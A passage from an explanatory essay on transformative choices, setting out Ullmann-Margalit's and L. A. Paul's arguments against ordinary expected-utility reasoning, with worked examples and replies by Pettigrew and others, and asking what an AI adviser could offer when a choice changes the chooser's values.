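# Transformative choices and the limits of means-end advice when ends change

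## Means, ends and choices that change what the chooser wants

A transformative choice includes an option that would change the person who takes it, by giving them a new kind of experience, changing what they most deeply want, or both. Becoming a parent is the standard example. On the usual account of rational choice, people should choose whatever best serves what they want, which is a problem when what they want depends on what they choose. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul shaped the debate about this problem, Ullmann-Margalit in a 2006 paper on "big decisions" and Paul in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*.

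Someone who is content without children and is deciding whether to adopt faces the question of whether to rely on his present values or those he would have afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who spent a long time over that decision himself, describes this difficulty in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). The person's present values might push him to remain childless. Yet some people who were fairly indifferent to having a child come to value that child above almost everything else once it arrives. He could therefore choose something he does not much want now and come to want it because he chose it. Emigration raises the same difficulty, since research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that migrants' values shift towards those of their new society.

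### Means and ends

An end is something a person wants for its own sake. Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to the ends one already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates a failure of it with a case from the philosopher John Broome. A hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the fire kills him. None of his beliefs is false, but he does not take the one step that his intention requires.

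The reverse case is a madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything, knows which button will start one, and presses it. His intentions and beliefs fit together, but philosophers disagree about whether he had any reason to press the button. On desire-based theories, what people have reason to do depends on their own strongest desires, while on value-based theories it depends on what is worth pursuing, whatever they desire.

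David Hume gave the best-known argument for confining reason to means in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reasoning can uncover causes and effects, but that these discoveries do not move anyone who is indifferent to both. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the arithmetic alone would not motivate him. This is the basis for Hume's famous claim that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" means desires as well as emotions. He also argued that a passion cannot conflict with reason, because it does not represent anything and so cannot be false. Anger, for example, is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or being more than five feet tall.

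Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, strictly speaking, he blamed the judgement and not the passion. Without either mistake, he argued, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or one's own lesser good to one's greater.

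Hume called reason the slave of the passions, but on his view an adviser who never disputes an end can still change what a person wants by correcting a belief on which the desire depends. He imagined wanting a fruit because he expected it to taste excellent, and losing the desire as soon as someone convinced him he was mistaken. His view gives the adviser nothing to say against a desire that doesn't rest on a mistake.

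Philosophers often use "Humean" for the long-standing thesis that instrumental rationality is the only kind of rationality in action, though Hume himself probably did not hold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many interpreters think his view was more radical. On their reading, only beliefs can be reasonable or unreasonable, so someone who fails to take the means to their ends, like the hotel guest, makes no error of reason. Kieran Setiya, among others, disputes this reading.

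It also suggests a division of labour in which people set the ends and AI finds the means. An AI adviser, meaning an AI system that recommends actions to serve a person's ends, would search for options and estimate where each might lead, and the person's own values would determine the ranking. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, divides the work in roughly this way, and argues that AI still cannot make transformative choices rational.

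People already ask AI systems for advice on personal decisions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adult internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including entertainment, in the past six months. Of that group, 38% had asked it for advice on matters such as relationships or life choices, or about one in ten American adult internet users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of some 639,000 sampled conversations with the company's Claude models involved requests for personal guidance, including questions about whether to take a job or move halfway across the world.

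### Expected utility

Few choices come with a guarantee about where they lead. Decision theorists handle the uncertainty with expected utility, which turns means-end reasoning into arithmetic. For an option *a*:

EU(*a*) = sum over states *s* of P(*s* given *a*) × U(*a* and *s*)

The states are the ways the world might turn out, described so that exactly one will obtain. P is the person's credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that a state will obtain if she takes the option. The formula includes "given *a*" because the option can affect the odds. For example, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book draft by Pettigrew (2017), a learner driver decides whether to practise for a test, and practice presumably makes a pass more likely. U is the person's utility, a number for how much she values the outcome, all things considered. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible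 utilities, weighted by credence. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility, or any of the top ones if several tie.

The theory does not require people to be selfish. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a utility function that reflects this. The theory is Humean in that it takes a person's values as given and derives from them what the person should do.

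The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. She would most like to stay dry with her hands free, but would rather carry the umbrella than get wet.

| Option | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
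| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take it. The 0 for getting wet is only the bottom of the scale that somebody chose, and it doesn't mean that a wet walk is worth nothing to her. If we double every utility and add 1, the outcomes score 11, 1 and 21, and taking the umbrella comes out at 11 and leaving it at 9. The advice stays the same under any rescaling that multiplies all the utilities by one positive number and adds a constant. Pettigrew compares utility to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different sizes of degree but measure the same temperatures, so it makes no sense to call one city four times as hot as another. Likewise, it makes no sense to say that someone values one outcome four times as much as another.

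The relative sizes of the gaps between the scores are meaningful. Suppose the walker had instead scored carrying the umbrella at 4, getting wet at 2 and walking free and dry at 8. The order of preference is unchanged, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The new scores describe a walker more willing to risk getting wet. The original scores put carrying the umbrella halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the first walker would need at least an even chance of dry weather to go without it. The new scores put it only a third of the way up, so the second walker needs only a one-in-three chance. The chance of dry weather is 0.4, so the first walker takes the umbrella and the second leaves it.

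Each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so two people's numbers can't be compared directly. Alice's 10 need not match Bob's 10. This doesn't matter when one person with one settled set of preferences is choosing for herself.

### Choices that change the chooser

Transformative choices can upset the calculation in two ways. The first is epistemic transformation, in which a person learns something from an experience that she could not have learned without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of Vegemite, an Australian spread with a distinctive taste that most American children never experience. Someone who tries it for the first time learns what it tastes like, but probably doesn't change in any other way, including in her friendships, her plans or her idea of a good life.

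Personal transformation is a change in a person's core preferences or values. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. Police work leaves very little room for self-direction, so she would find it frustrating with her current values. But people's values tend to drift towards those of their colleagues. If she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her slightly better than the conservation job would suit her with her current values.

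Parenthood, Paul's central case, involves both a new kind of experience and a change in preferences. Paul holds that people cannot know what being a parent will be like before they have a child, and that the child then reorders their priorities. Several philosophers reply that babysitting, or helping to raise a much younger sibling, teaches a good deal in advance. The encyclopedia's entry uses the term "transformative experience" only for experiences that change a person in both ways. In the wider sense, a transformative choice needs to involve only one of these changes. Either can cause a problem by itself, because the chooser may be unable to assign a utility to a new kind of experience, or may have more than one utility for the same outcome if her preferences change.

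Preferences also change without anyone choosing the change, and these cases are easier to describe. Pettigrew's Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now for a £6,000 trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but expects to have lost the taste for it by then. Erik must decide how much his later wishes should count, but those wishes will be the same whether or not he pays. Aneri's later wishes depend on her decision, so she cannot find out what she will want before she chooses.

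### Mira's offer

In an invented example, Mira can accept or decline an irreversible enhancement, a technical change that raises or adds to a person's mental or physical capacities. She now values staying as she is at 6 and the enhanced life at 3. If she accepts, her preferences will change, and she will value staying as she was at 2 and the enhanced life at 9. If she declines, her preferences will stay the same. To set uncertainty aside, suppose that Mira knows all this and that both options are sure to turn out as described.

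| Mira's preferences | Staying as she is | The enhanced life |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has now | 6 | 3 |
| Those she would have if enhanced | 2 | 9 |

With no uncertainty, each option's expected utility is the utility of its one outcome. On the first row Mira should decline, by 6 to 3, and on the second she should accept, by 9 to 2. She will be glad of whichever choice she makes, because if she stays unenhanced she will still prefer staying as she is, and if she is enhanced she will prefer her enhanced life. She therefore can't decide by asking which choice she will be glad of afterwards. Someone can also regret either choice: Pettigrew describes a writer, Cheragh, whose literary standards will rise if she finishes her novel, so that she will wish she had never bothered, but who will wish she had written it if she doesn't.

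Judging each option by the preferences she would have after taking it requires a common scale for the two rows, and so far nothing has provided one. This method compares the 6 for declining with the 9 for accepting, which come from different rows, and favors accepting. But halving the second row, to 1 and 4.5, represents exactly the same enhanced preferences, and the method then favors declining by 6 to 4.5. The difficulty of comparing Alice with Bob also arises when comparing one person's preferences before and after a choice.

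The formula includes U but doesn't specify whose U to use, or from what time. This gap doesn't show in the umbrella case, because the walker will want the same things at the end of her walk as at the start. An AI adviser could get every number in Mira's table right and still be unable to tell which row to base its advice on.

An adviser who supplies only means may have no ends left to serve. Ullmann-Margalit, who used the word "opting" for knowingly making an irrevocable choice of this kind, argued that the standard for judging the choice changes along with the chooser. Paul questions an earlier step. If Mira cannot know the value of a new kind of experience before having it, she has no basis for writing down a 9 at all. Alternatively, the adviser may have too many ends, in competing sets, and need a principle for choosing between them or combining them. Or Mira's present wishes, including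 any about what sort of person to become, may already give the adviser enough to go on.

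## Ullmann-Margalit's argument that the standard of choice changes too

In *Opting*, an essay for the 1984/85 yearbook of Berlin's Wissenschaftskolleg, Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newton's physics. Newton's laws hold for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She suggested that decision theory likewise fits middle-sized decisions but runs into problems with very small and very large ones. She kept the analogy in *Big Decisions* (2006) but changed part of the argument around it.

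### Picking and opting

Picking is at the small end of the scale. If someone offers you one candy from a bowl of identical candies, you would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take any particular one. A decision can be small in this sense even when the stakes are high. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, recounts a case from an earlier paper by Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in which a treasure lies behind one of two identical-looking doors. A great deal depends on which door you open, but it is rational to pick one at random.

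Opting lies at the big end of the scale of decisions and has four features. First, it transforms the core of the person fairly abruptly, changing much of what she believes and values. Second, it is irrevocable, because going back is impossible or would require too great a sacrifice. Third, she knows when she decides that the choice will transform her and that it is irrevocable. Fourth, she keeps thinking about the option she turned down. She mentions it when she tells the story of her life, and she may judge how her life has gone by comparing it with that option. Ullmann-Margalit thought this last feature might follow from the other three.

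Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person deciding between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a physicist. The pianist is choosing between two new lives, whereas Mira can also keep her current life. Ullmann-Margalit left out changes that happen to people, such as an accident or a military draft, and decisions that officials make mainly for others.

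Ullmann-Margalit thought it might strictly make no sense to talk of reversing a big decision that has changed a person's beliefs and values, even though many such decisions look reversible from the outside. An emigrant can buy a ticket home, but if her beliefs and values have changed, she will not return as the person who left.

### Converting and drifting

A person is opting only if she believes that she has a genuine choice between at least two viable options, that the choice will change who she is at her core, and that she cannot reverse it.

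Ullmann-Margalit distinguished opting from converting, in which a person feels compelled and sees no other way. She suspected that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a Russian peasant. Converts typically also condemn the life they have left. An onlooker may be unable to tell converting from opting, and a change of religion doesn't show that someone is a convert in this sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, and she thought such cases could be ordinary decisions or, occasionally, opting.

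Someone who lacks the second belief is drifting. He makes one modest decision after another and sees only in retrospect that together they fixed the course of his life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who report that lawbreakers often enter a life of crime this way, without ever deciding to.

Ullmann-Margalit's problem applies to opting because people expect reasons to guide it, as they guide ordinary decisions. She thought that conversion is usually driven by causes and psychological motives, while a drifter never faces the big question. She also speculated that people find opting so hard to face that they disguise it from themselves, either by pretending the decision is an ordinary one or by dwelling on one option until it seems inevitable.

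### The rationality base and its three levels

Ullmann-Margalit's account of rational choice draws on the philosopher Jon Elster. On this account, a rational action is the best way to satisfy all of a person's desires, given their beliefs. The beliefs must rest on the right amount of evidence, and both the beliefs and the desires must be consistent. Those beliefs and desires are the person's rationality base. In *Difficult Choices*, Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argued that on this kind of theory no choice is difficult in principle, because if the aim is to maximise some value, only the calculation can be difficult. She counted big decisions among the challenges to that view.

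The 1984/85 essay distinguishes three levels at which a rationality base can shift. The top level consists of the principles of rationality, such as the rule to maximise expected utility. Ullmann-Margalit's example of a shift at this level is Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which scientists may exchange one canon of rationality for another. The bottom level consists of particular credences and utilities, like the walker's 0.6 credence in rain. The middle level organises how a person comes to assign those values, including how they divide up the world and what they notice and treat as evidence.

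Ullmann-Margalit placed opting at the middle level. She compared the change to a gestalt switch, as when the figure and background of a picture trade places. A person can keep the same principles of rationality through this change, so the top level need not change. A person can calculate changes at the bottom level, so they are too orderly to be what she had in mind.

One method for doing so is probability kinematics, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed. It spreads a change in one belief through the rest:

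new P(*A*) = old P(*A* given *E*) × new P(*E*) + old P(*A* given not-*E*) × new P(not-*E*)

Suppose the walker with the umbrella is on her way to an outdoor concert. Her credence that the organisers will cancel it is 0.5 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.6 in rain, her overall credence in a cancellation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.34. If a look at the sky raises her credence in rain to 0.8, her credence in a cancellation rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42. She could have worked out this second figure before looking up, because looking up doesn't change the 0.5 or the 0.1.

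Opting changes too many beliefs and desires at once and disturbs the connections between them. In the walker's case, the 0.5 and the 0.1 would change too, and she might stop sorting the day's possibilities by the weather. Jeffrey's formula would then have no fixed numbers to work from.

Ullmann-Margalit assumes that opting changes the middle layer, but she doesn't show that becoming a parent or emigrating does. Some big changes may be simpler. In Pettigrew's police example, Aneri's drift towards conformity could be a fairly predictable change in the bottom layer, her utilities.

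In 2006 Ullmann-Margalit added an argument about people's most basic frameworks. In a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes, she writes that "the choice to be moral cannot be justified by appeal to moral reasons". Reasons always come from within some framework, so on her view people choose the most basic ones without reasons.

Ben-Menahem replies that this argument treats a person's convictions as a deductive system, with axioms that nobody can prove within the system. Actual beliefs have no such structure, and people revise even basic norms when they dislike the consequences. A contented meat-eater who learns how cattle farming harms the environment might become a vegetarian, and later leave a religion that demands animal sacrifice.

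This is a good reply to the 2006 addition, but it is less effective against the original argument. The meat-eater has her reasons before she changes, whereas in the cases that trouble Ullmann-Margalit, the new values result from the choice.

### The argument in steps

The 1984/85 argument can be set out in six steps. The essay does not state the fifth, but the conclusion depends on it.

1. Whether a choice is rational depends on the chooser's rationality base.
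2. Opting replaces that base with a new one.
3. The chooser cannot know beforehand what the new base will be.
4. She can therefore judge the options only from her present base.
5. To find the best option, she must also take into account the base she will have when she lives with the result.
6. She therefore has no way of finding the best option.

Without step 5, the argument would show only that the chooser relies on her present beliefs and desires, as everyone does. Ullmann-Margalit grants that nobody could do better than to choose by all of their present beliefs and desires, including beliefs about their future states.

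### Judging the choice afterwards

Later events don't normally change whether a choice was rational. The walker was right to take her umbrella even if the day stays dry, because she had a 0.6 credence in rain when she left. Later values might seem equally irrelevant. The essay says that the new base is the standard for what the person does after the turning point. It doesn't follow that the new base is also the standard for the turning point itself.

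But the chooser knows in advance that her values are likely to change, and she will live with the result under the new ones. She therefore has some reason to consider them now, even though what she thinks later can't make a rational choice irrational in retrospect. This supports only a weak form of step 5, since it leaves open how much weight the later values should get.

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) argues that ordinary rational choice theory can already handle this. On her account, a person can choose by her present preferences once they take into account what she expects to want later. Someone who learns that she might be ecstatic as a parent may decide the risk is worth taking. If Chang is right, step 6 doesn't follow. Ullmann-Margalit would presumably answer that the chooser still reasons from inside what she called "the prison of his present rationality base", because the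 chooser's present values determine how much the later ones count.

A footnote to *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having them. He eventually had a child and became boring in just the way he had feared, but he was happy. In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, he had not wanted, as "Old Person", to have the preferences of "New Person", but as New Person he had them and seemed to approve of having them. She considers such higher-order preferences crucial to understanding the story. She asks whether he opted rightly, and then who is asking that question and on whose behalf anyone could answer it.

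His happiness doesn't prove that he chose well. He is judging the result by preferences that the choice gave him, and he might have been just as content without children, judging by his original preferences. If later approval were enough, taking a drug that made people content with any life would always be a good choice. But if Old Person cared about being happy and had good evidence that he would be happy as a parent, he had a reason to have the child before he chose. The footnote mentions only that he foresaw becoming boring, so he may not have expected to like it.

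Ben-Menahem takes the 2006 argument to cast doubt on whether the earlier and later values belong to the same person. Ullmann-Margalit's claim is more modest. In another footnote, she says she prefers to speak of "personality identity" rather than personal identity. Old Person and New Person are one man with two personalities, and the problem is which personality should set the standard.

### Unknown, or only different?

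The man who feared becoming boring knew roughly what he would become, which seems to contradict the claim in step 3 that the new base is unknowable. Yet in the same 2006 paper Ullmann-Margalit calls opting "a gamble on one's future self", because people who opt don't know their future personality. She is describing two problems. In one the chooser doesn't know her later values, and in the other she knows them well enough but they conflict with her present ones.

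A chooser who does not know what she will later prefer may still be able to use decision theory by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose Mira no longer knows how the enhancement would change her. She gives a credence of 0.5 to the enhanced preferences in her original table, which put the enhanced life at 9, and 0.5 to a different set, which would put it at 4. The average is 6.5, slightly better than the 6 she now gives to staying as she is. But the average is meaningful only if the two sets share a common scale, which her credences do not provide. Halving the values in the first set, as before, changes only their scale, yet it reduces the 9 to 4.5 and the average to 4.25, so staying as she is comes out ahead.

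Ullmann-Margalit may have meant a deeper ignorance, in which the chooser can't describe the bases she might end up with and so can't assign credences to them. Without credences, the averaging couldn't begin. But this is a much stronger claim about how little people can foresee, and the man in Ullmann-Margalit's footnote doesn't fit it.

The conflict is a problem even when the chooser knows everything relevant. Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, imagines Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and knows that, like Mira, she will be glad of whichever choice she makes. Baumann sets her present preferences aside because he thinks she is deciding on behalf of her future self. Her two possible sets of later preferences then favor opposite choices, and he finds no further criterion for ranking them. He concludes that in big decisions there is often no better option.

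Baumann's conclusion depends heavily on leaving out what Simone wants now, which many people would consider relevant. But his case does show that the argument doesn't need step 3. The new base only has to rank the options differently from the old one, as it does in Mira's table, where she knows every number in advance. Without step 3, Ullmann-Margalit's middle layer matters much less, because a small, fully calculable change in utilities could produce the same conflict.

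The revised argument depends instead on the premise that no standard outranks the two bases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had written with Ullmann-Margalit on decision-making, rejects this premise. In *Deciding to Opt* (2023), he suggests that people should ask which option would make their lives better, not which would satisfy their preferences. He admits that this requires an account of a good life, which may be hard to settle. Baumann doubts that turning to happiness would help, because how happy someone counts as being depends on her range of experience and her standards, both of which can differ between her possible future selves.

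### Optimal, reasonable and not mad

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that there is a rational way to opt. Since a person can be irrational about something only if there is a rational way of doing it, she did not conclude that people who opt are irrational. She distinguished three senses of "rational": optimal, reasonable and, weakest of all, not mad. Her argument concerns only the first. Edward VIII may have had no way to establish that abdicating was his best option, but that doesn't mean he was mad to abdicate. She left open whether anyone can opt reasonably, though she suggested that it is reasonable to break a big decision into reversible steps where possible.

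Someone picking between identical candies is not irrational for taking one over another, and would lose nothing by taking a different one. In opting, however, each base may strongly favour one option, so a coin toss could produce a result that is very bad by one of the two standards. Chang reads Ullmann-Margalit as holding that the chooser can only make an arbitrary "leap of faith". Even on that reading, some choices would be mistakes. Suppose a second clinic offers Mira a cruder enhancement, which would change her preferences in the same way but which she would value at 1 now and at 5 afterwards. The original enhancement scores 3 and 9, so the cruder one is worse by both sets of preferences, and she can rule it out without deciding which set should count.

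## Paul's argument that the value of a new experience cannot be known

Mira could rule out the cruder enhancement because she had a number for the value of each life under each set of preferences. Paul argues that people facing a new kind of experience cannot have such numbers. If Paul is right, Mira can say how much she values staying as she is, but she has no rational way to assign numbers to the enhanced life.

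### From the vampire to the first child

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, Paul imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would permanently give her immortality, great strength and new senses, but she would have to drink blood and avoid sunlight. Her friends have all become vampires and love their new lives, but they tell her that a human can't understand what it is like. She therefore can't picture both lives and choose the one she prefers. It would be risky to rely only on her friends' enthusiasm, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

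A choice of breakfast can have the same structure. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul describes a traveller in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never tasted. Some people love durian and others find it disgusting. The traveller can't choose by taste, because she can't assign a value to the taste of durian. Little is at stake, so she can just try it. Paul is more concerned with choices that will also change the rest of a person's life.

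Paul's main example from ordinary life is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) compares a prospective parent with Mary, the neuroscientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has learned all the science of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she goes outside and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Paul adds that Mary couldn't have known beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. She therefore couldn't have known how much she would value seeing it.

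Paul thinks having a first child is new in the same way. Nothing in a childless person's life resembles the combination of exhaustion, hormonal change and attachment to her own newborn. She may feel elated, or she may become depressed. Her feelings will affect how much she cares about her career, her partner and her cat.

The argument has five steps:

1. In a choice such as whether to have a first child, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it would be like for the chooser to live it.
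2. If the experience is of a new kind, she can learn what it is like only by having it.
3. If she doesn't know what it is like, she can't rationally give it a value, even a rough one.
4. She needs that value to work out which option has the highest expected utility.
5. She therefore can't choose rationally by comparing the options in this way.

The conclusion applies to remaining childless as much as to having a child, since both choices rest on the same comparison. On Paul's view, someone who correctly predicts that she will love being a parent has only made a lucky guess, because she had no evidence for the prediction when she made it.

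Decision theorists have rules for people who can't assign probabilities. The cautious "maximin" rule, for example, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that these rules still require values for the outcomes. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use maximin to order the steak over the seafood, because she has eaten good and bad seafood before. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but she doesn't know how delicious or disgusting it might be.

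### How far the conclusion reaches

Paul's conclusion applies to people who decide whether to become parents by imagining what each outcome would be like for them, which she considers the normal way to make such choices in modern Western culture. Someone with other grounds, such as a king who needs an heir, can still rationally choose to become a parent. A person could also rely entirely on facts about how people in general respond to parenthood, although Paul finds this unsatisfying for a decision about one's own life. She proposes choosing according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (Bykvist and Stefánsson, 2017) also describes her conclusion as depending on this cultural view of rational decision-making.

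Paul also assumes that a rational choice requires good reasoning. Pettigrew illustrates this with a man who takes an umbrella because he always dresses as much like Mary Poppins as he can. Taking it happens to maximise his expected utility. If decision theory evaluates only the choice, he has chosen rationally, but if it also governs his deliberation, he hasn't. Not knowing one's own utilities is a problem for deliberation, but a person could still choose the best option by luck. Paul sometimes makes the stronger claim that the utility isn't defined before the experience, in which case there would be no best option to choose. But her comparison with Frank Jackson's Mary supports only the claim that the utility can't be known.

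How many real choices fit Paul's description is partly an empirical question. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, surveyed people about what matters to them in such choices and found that what an outcome would be like often plays only a minor role. They give the example of a woman deciding whether to have a child. Her partner's wishes count for 40% of her decision, money for 35% and what parenthood would be like for 25%. For each consideration, she divides one point between the two options. Her partner very much wants a child, so having one gets the whole point, and money favours neither option, so each gets half. Having a child then scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575 before she considers what it would be like. Remaining childless scores 0.175, and the unknown consideration can raise this to at most 0.425, so she can rank having a child higher without knowing what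 parenthood is like.

Paul would object that life as a parent might be so good or so bad that it outweighs every other consideration. Reuter and Messerli's model excludes this by fixing in advance how much the unknown experience can count. That seems fair for someone who has decided to give her own experience only limited weight, but it doesn't help someone who would regret having a child if daily life as a parent made her miserable, whatever her partner wanted.

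The argument may also apply to far more choices than Paul intended. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that accepting a first date carries a small chance of eventually becoming a parent. An expected utility has to include every possible outcome, so a missing value for parenthood would make the date's expected utility impossible to calculate. Since almost any decision could lead to a new experience, decision theory would then be nearly useless. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices. But lower stakes only make a missing value matter less. The value is still missing, so this restriction doesn't explain why the calculation works for the date.

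### Similar experiences and the Mystery Closet

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn a good deal about parenthood from similar experiences. Paul answers that looking after other people's children is different in kind from having one's own. A babysitter learns how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but she doesn't go through pregnancy and birth, or the hormonal changes that come with them, and the child isn't hers.

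This shows that a babysitter has something left to learn, but Paul needs to show more, because she accepts that ordinary people can choose rationally with only approximate values. Dougherty and colleagues describe a childless kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children and watching them develop, and who doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks. He has some basis for predicting how much he would value being a parent. Likewise, someone revolted by every intensely salty food has reason to expect to dislike Vegemite. Sharadin (2015) also argues that reasonable expectations about an experience are enough for a rational choice. Paul's claim that the chooser has no idea at all is more plausible for someone deciding whether to become a vampire than for the kindergarten teacher.

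Dougherty and colleagues then describe a case in which the chooser knows nothing about what the experience is like. A funfair has a "Mystery Closet", where visitors have an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and thousands have gone in, all of whom say they greatly valued it. A new visitor has no idea what will happen inside, but she has excellent evidence that she will value it, and it would be rational for her to go in.

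The case is a counterexample to the third step of Paul's argument, because the visitor can judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never been tortured also clearly has good reason to turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it. People can even judge the value of experiences they will never have and nobody can describe to them. A dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging is clearly enjoying itself, though no human knows what it is like to be a dog.

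In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul agreed that a visitor can rationally rely on the uniform testimony in the Mystery Closet case. She replied that many transformative experiences are different because people value them very differently. This is true of parenthood, but her concession is a large one, because if uniform testimony can reveal the value of an unknown experience, then newness alone doesn't make that value unknowable. The difficulty comes from mixed evidence, which people can also have about familiar things. Dougherty and colleagues illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to say how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though nobody needs a new experience to understand the possibilities.

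### The unknown utility as one more uncertainty

Expected utility was designed for mixed evidence. In Pettigrew's blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, a person can enter a room where she will either gain or lose £5. She knows the utility of winning and the utility of losing, even though the utility of entering at first looks unknown. If she treats the two as separate outcomes, she needs only a credence in each. Pettigrew treats an unknown experience the same way, by letting the possible states of the world include facts about the chooser, such as "I become a parent and value it at 10".

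Suppose Mira no longer knows how much she would value the enhanced life if she accepted the offer. From the reports of people who have had the enhancement, she concludes that there is a 3/4 chance that her later self would value it at 9 and a 1/4 chance that her later self would value it at only 1. Assume for now that these numbers are on the same scale as the 6 she gives to staying as she is. The expected value of the enhanced life is then:

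3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × 1 = 6.75 + 0.25 = 7

On this calculation she should accept, since accepting scores 7 and declining scores 6. She doesn't need to know what the enhanced life is like, only how likely she is to value it at each level. Her credence doesn't need to be very exact either, because the two options would tie only if the chance of a 9 were 5/8.

The size of the possible loss can matter more than the number of satisfied people. Pettigrew imagines that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3 and 30% value it at −12. Most of these parents are glad to have children, but the expected value is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. A person who values remaining childless at 0 and has no other evidence about herself should remain childless.

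Paul doubts that a chooser can always know the range of values a new experience might have. Pettigrew replies that the chooser can usually set some limits. Whatever Vegemite tastes like, trying it will be better than severe pain and less valuable than seeing a loved one happy. The limits for an irreversible enhancement would be much wider, and the result could depend heavily on where Mira sets them. If the worse possibility were −7 instead of 1, the expected value would fall from 7 to 5 and she should decline. Testimony may also be biased, because some societies pressure parents to say they are happy. Pettigrew answers that we should give less weight to reports people would probably make even if they were false. These are serious practical difficulties, but they also arise when a doctor predicts how well a drug will work.

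### Alienation and authenticity

Paul thinks this calculation omits something important even if it is correct. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she writes that people can know the likelihood of a certain amount of joy and stress without knowing the particular character of life as a parent, which they want to know about before they give up their current lives. In her 2014 book, she argues that people who set that character aside and follow the statistics become alienated from their own decisions. They would face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality" instead of making an authentic choice, one based on their own perspective, reasons and values.

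Paul gives the example of Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one anyway because she has learned that doing so will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, because Anne seems to ignore her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Anne has simply changed her mind. Her utility depends on her preferences, so evidence that a child would maximise it is evidence that a child would satisfy them. They also distinguish two meanings of "first-personal", which can refer to learning about an outcome by imagining oneself in it or to aiming to satisfy one's own desires. Authenticity may require Anne to aim at satisfying her own desires, but she can do this without imagining herself in the outcome.

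Pettigrew makes a similar point about Paul's comparison with people who let society make their moral decisions. Someone who follows the majority on a moral question may not think the majority's view reveals anything about her own values, but Mira consults other people's reports because she thinks they are evidence of what she would value.

According to Villiger's survey *Transformative Experience* (2024), Paul has accepted that relying on testimony can sometimes be rational, but she thinks it usually makes the choice less authentic. She allows an exception when science can predict the value of an outcome very accurately. For example, someone can authentically refuse heroin without trying it because the evidence of long-term harm is so clear. A sufficiently accurate AI prediction would presumably qualify too. But if strong evidence from other people can guide an authentic choice, relying on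 weaker evidence seems to make the choice riskier but no less authentic.

### Moss and the exceptional group

The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different objection to Pettigrew's calculation, which he discusses in his book draft. She thinks that credences, like ordinary beliefs, can amount to knowledge, and that only credences that are knowledge can give a person a reason to act. Credences based on statistics often aren't. About 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but someone who meets a 35-year-old man can't conclude from this that he has a 0.7% chance of dying in that time, because he belongs to narrower groups, such as men and 35-year-olds, whose death rates may be quite different.

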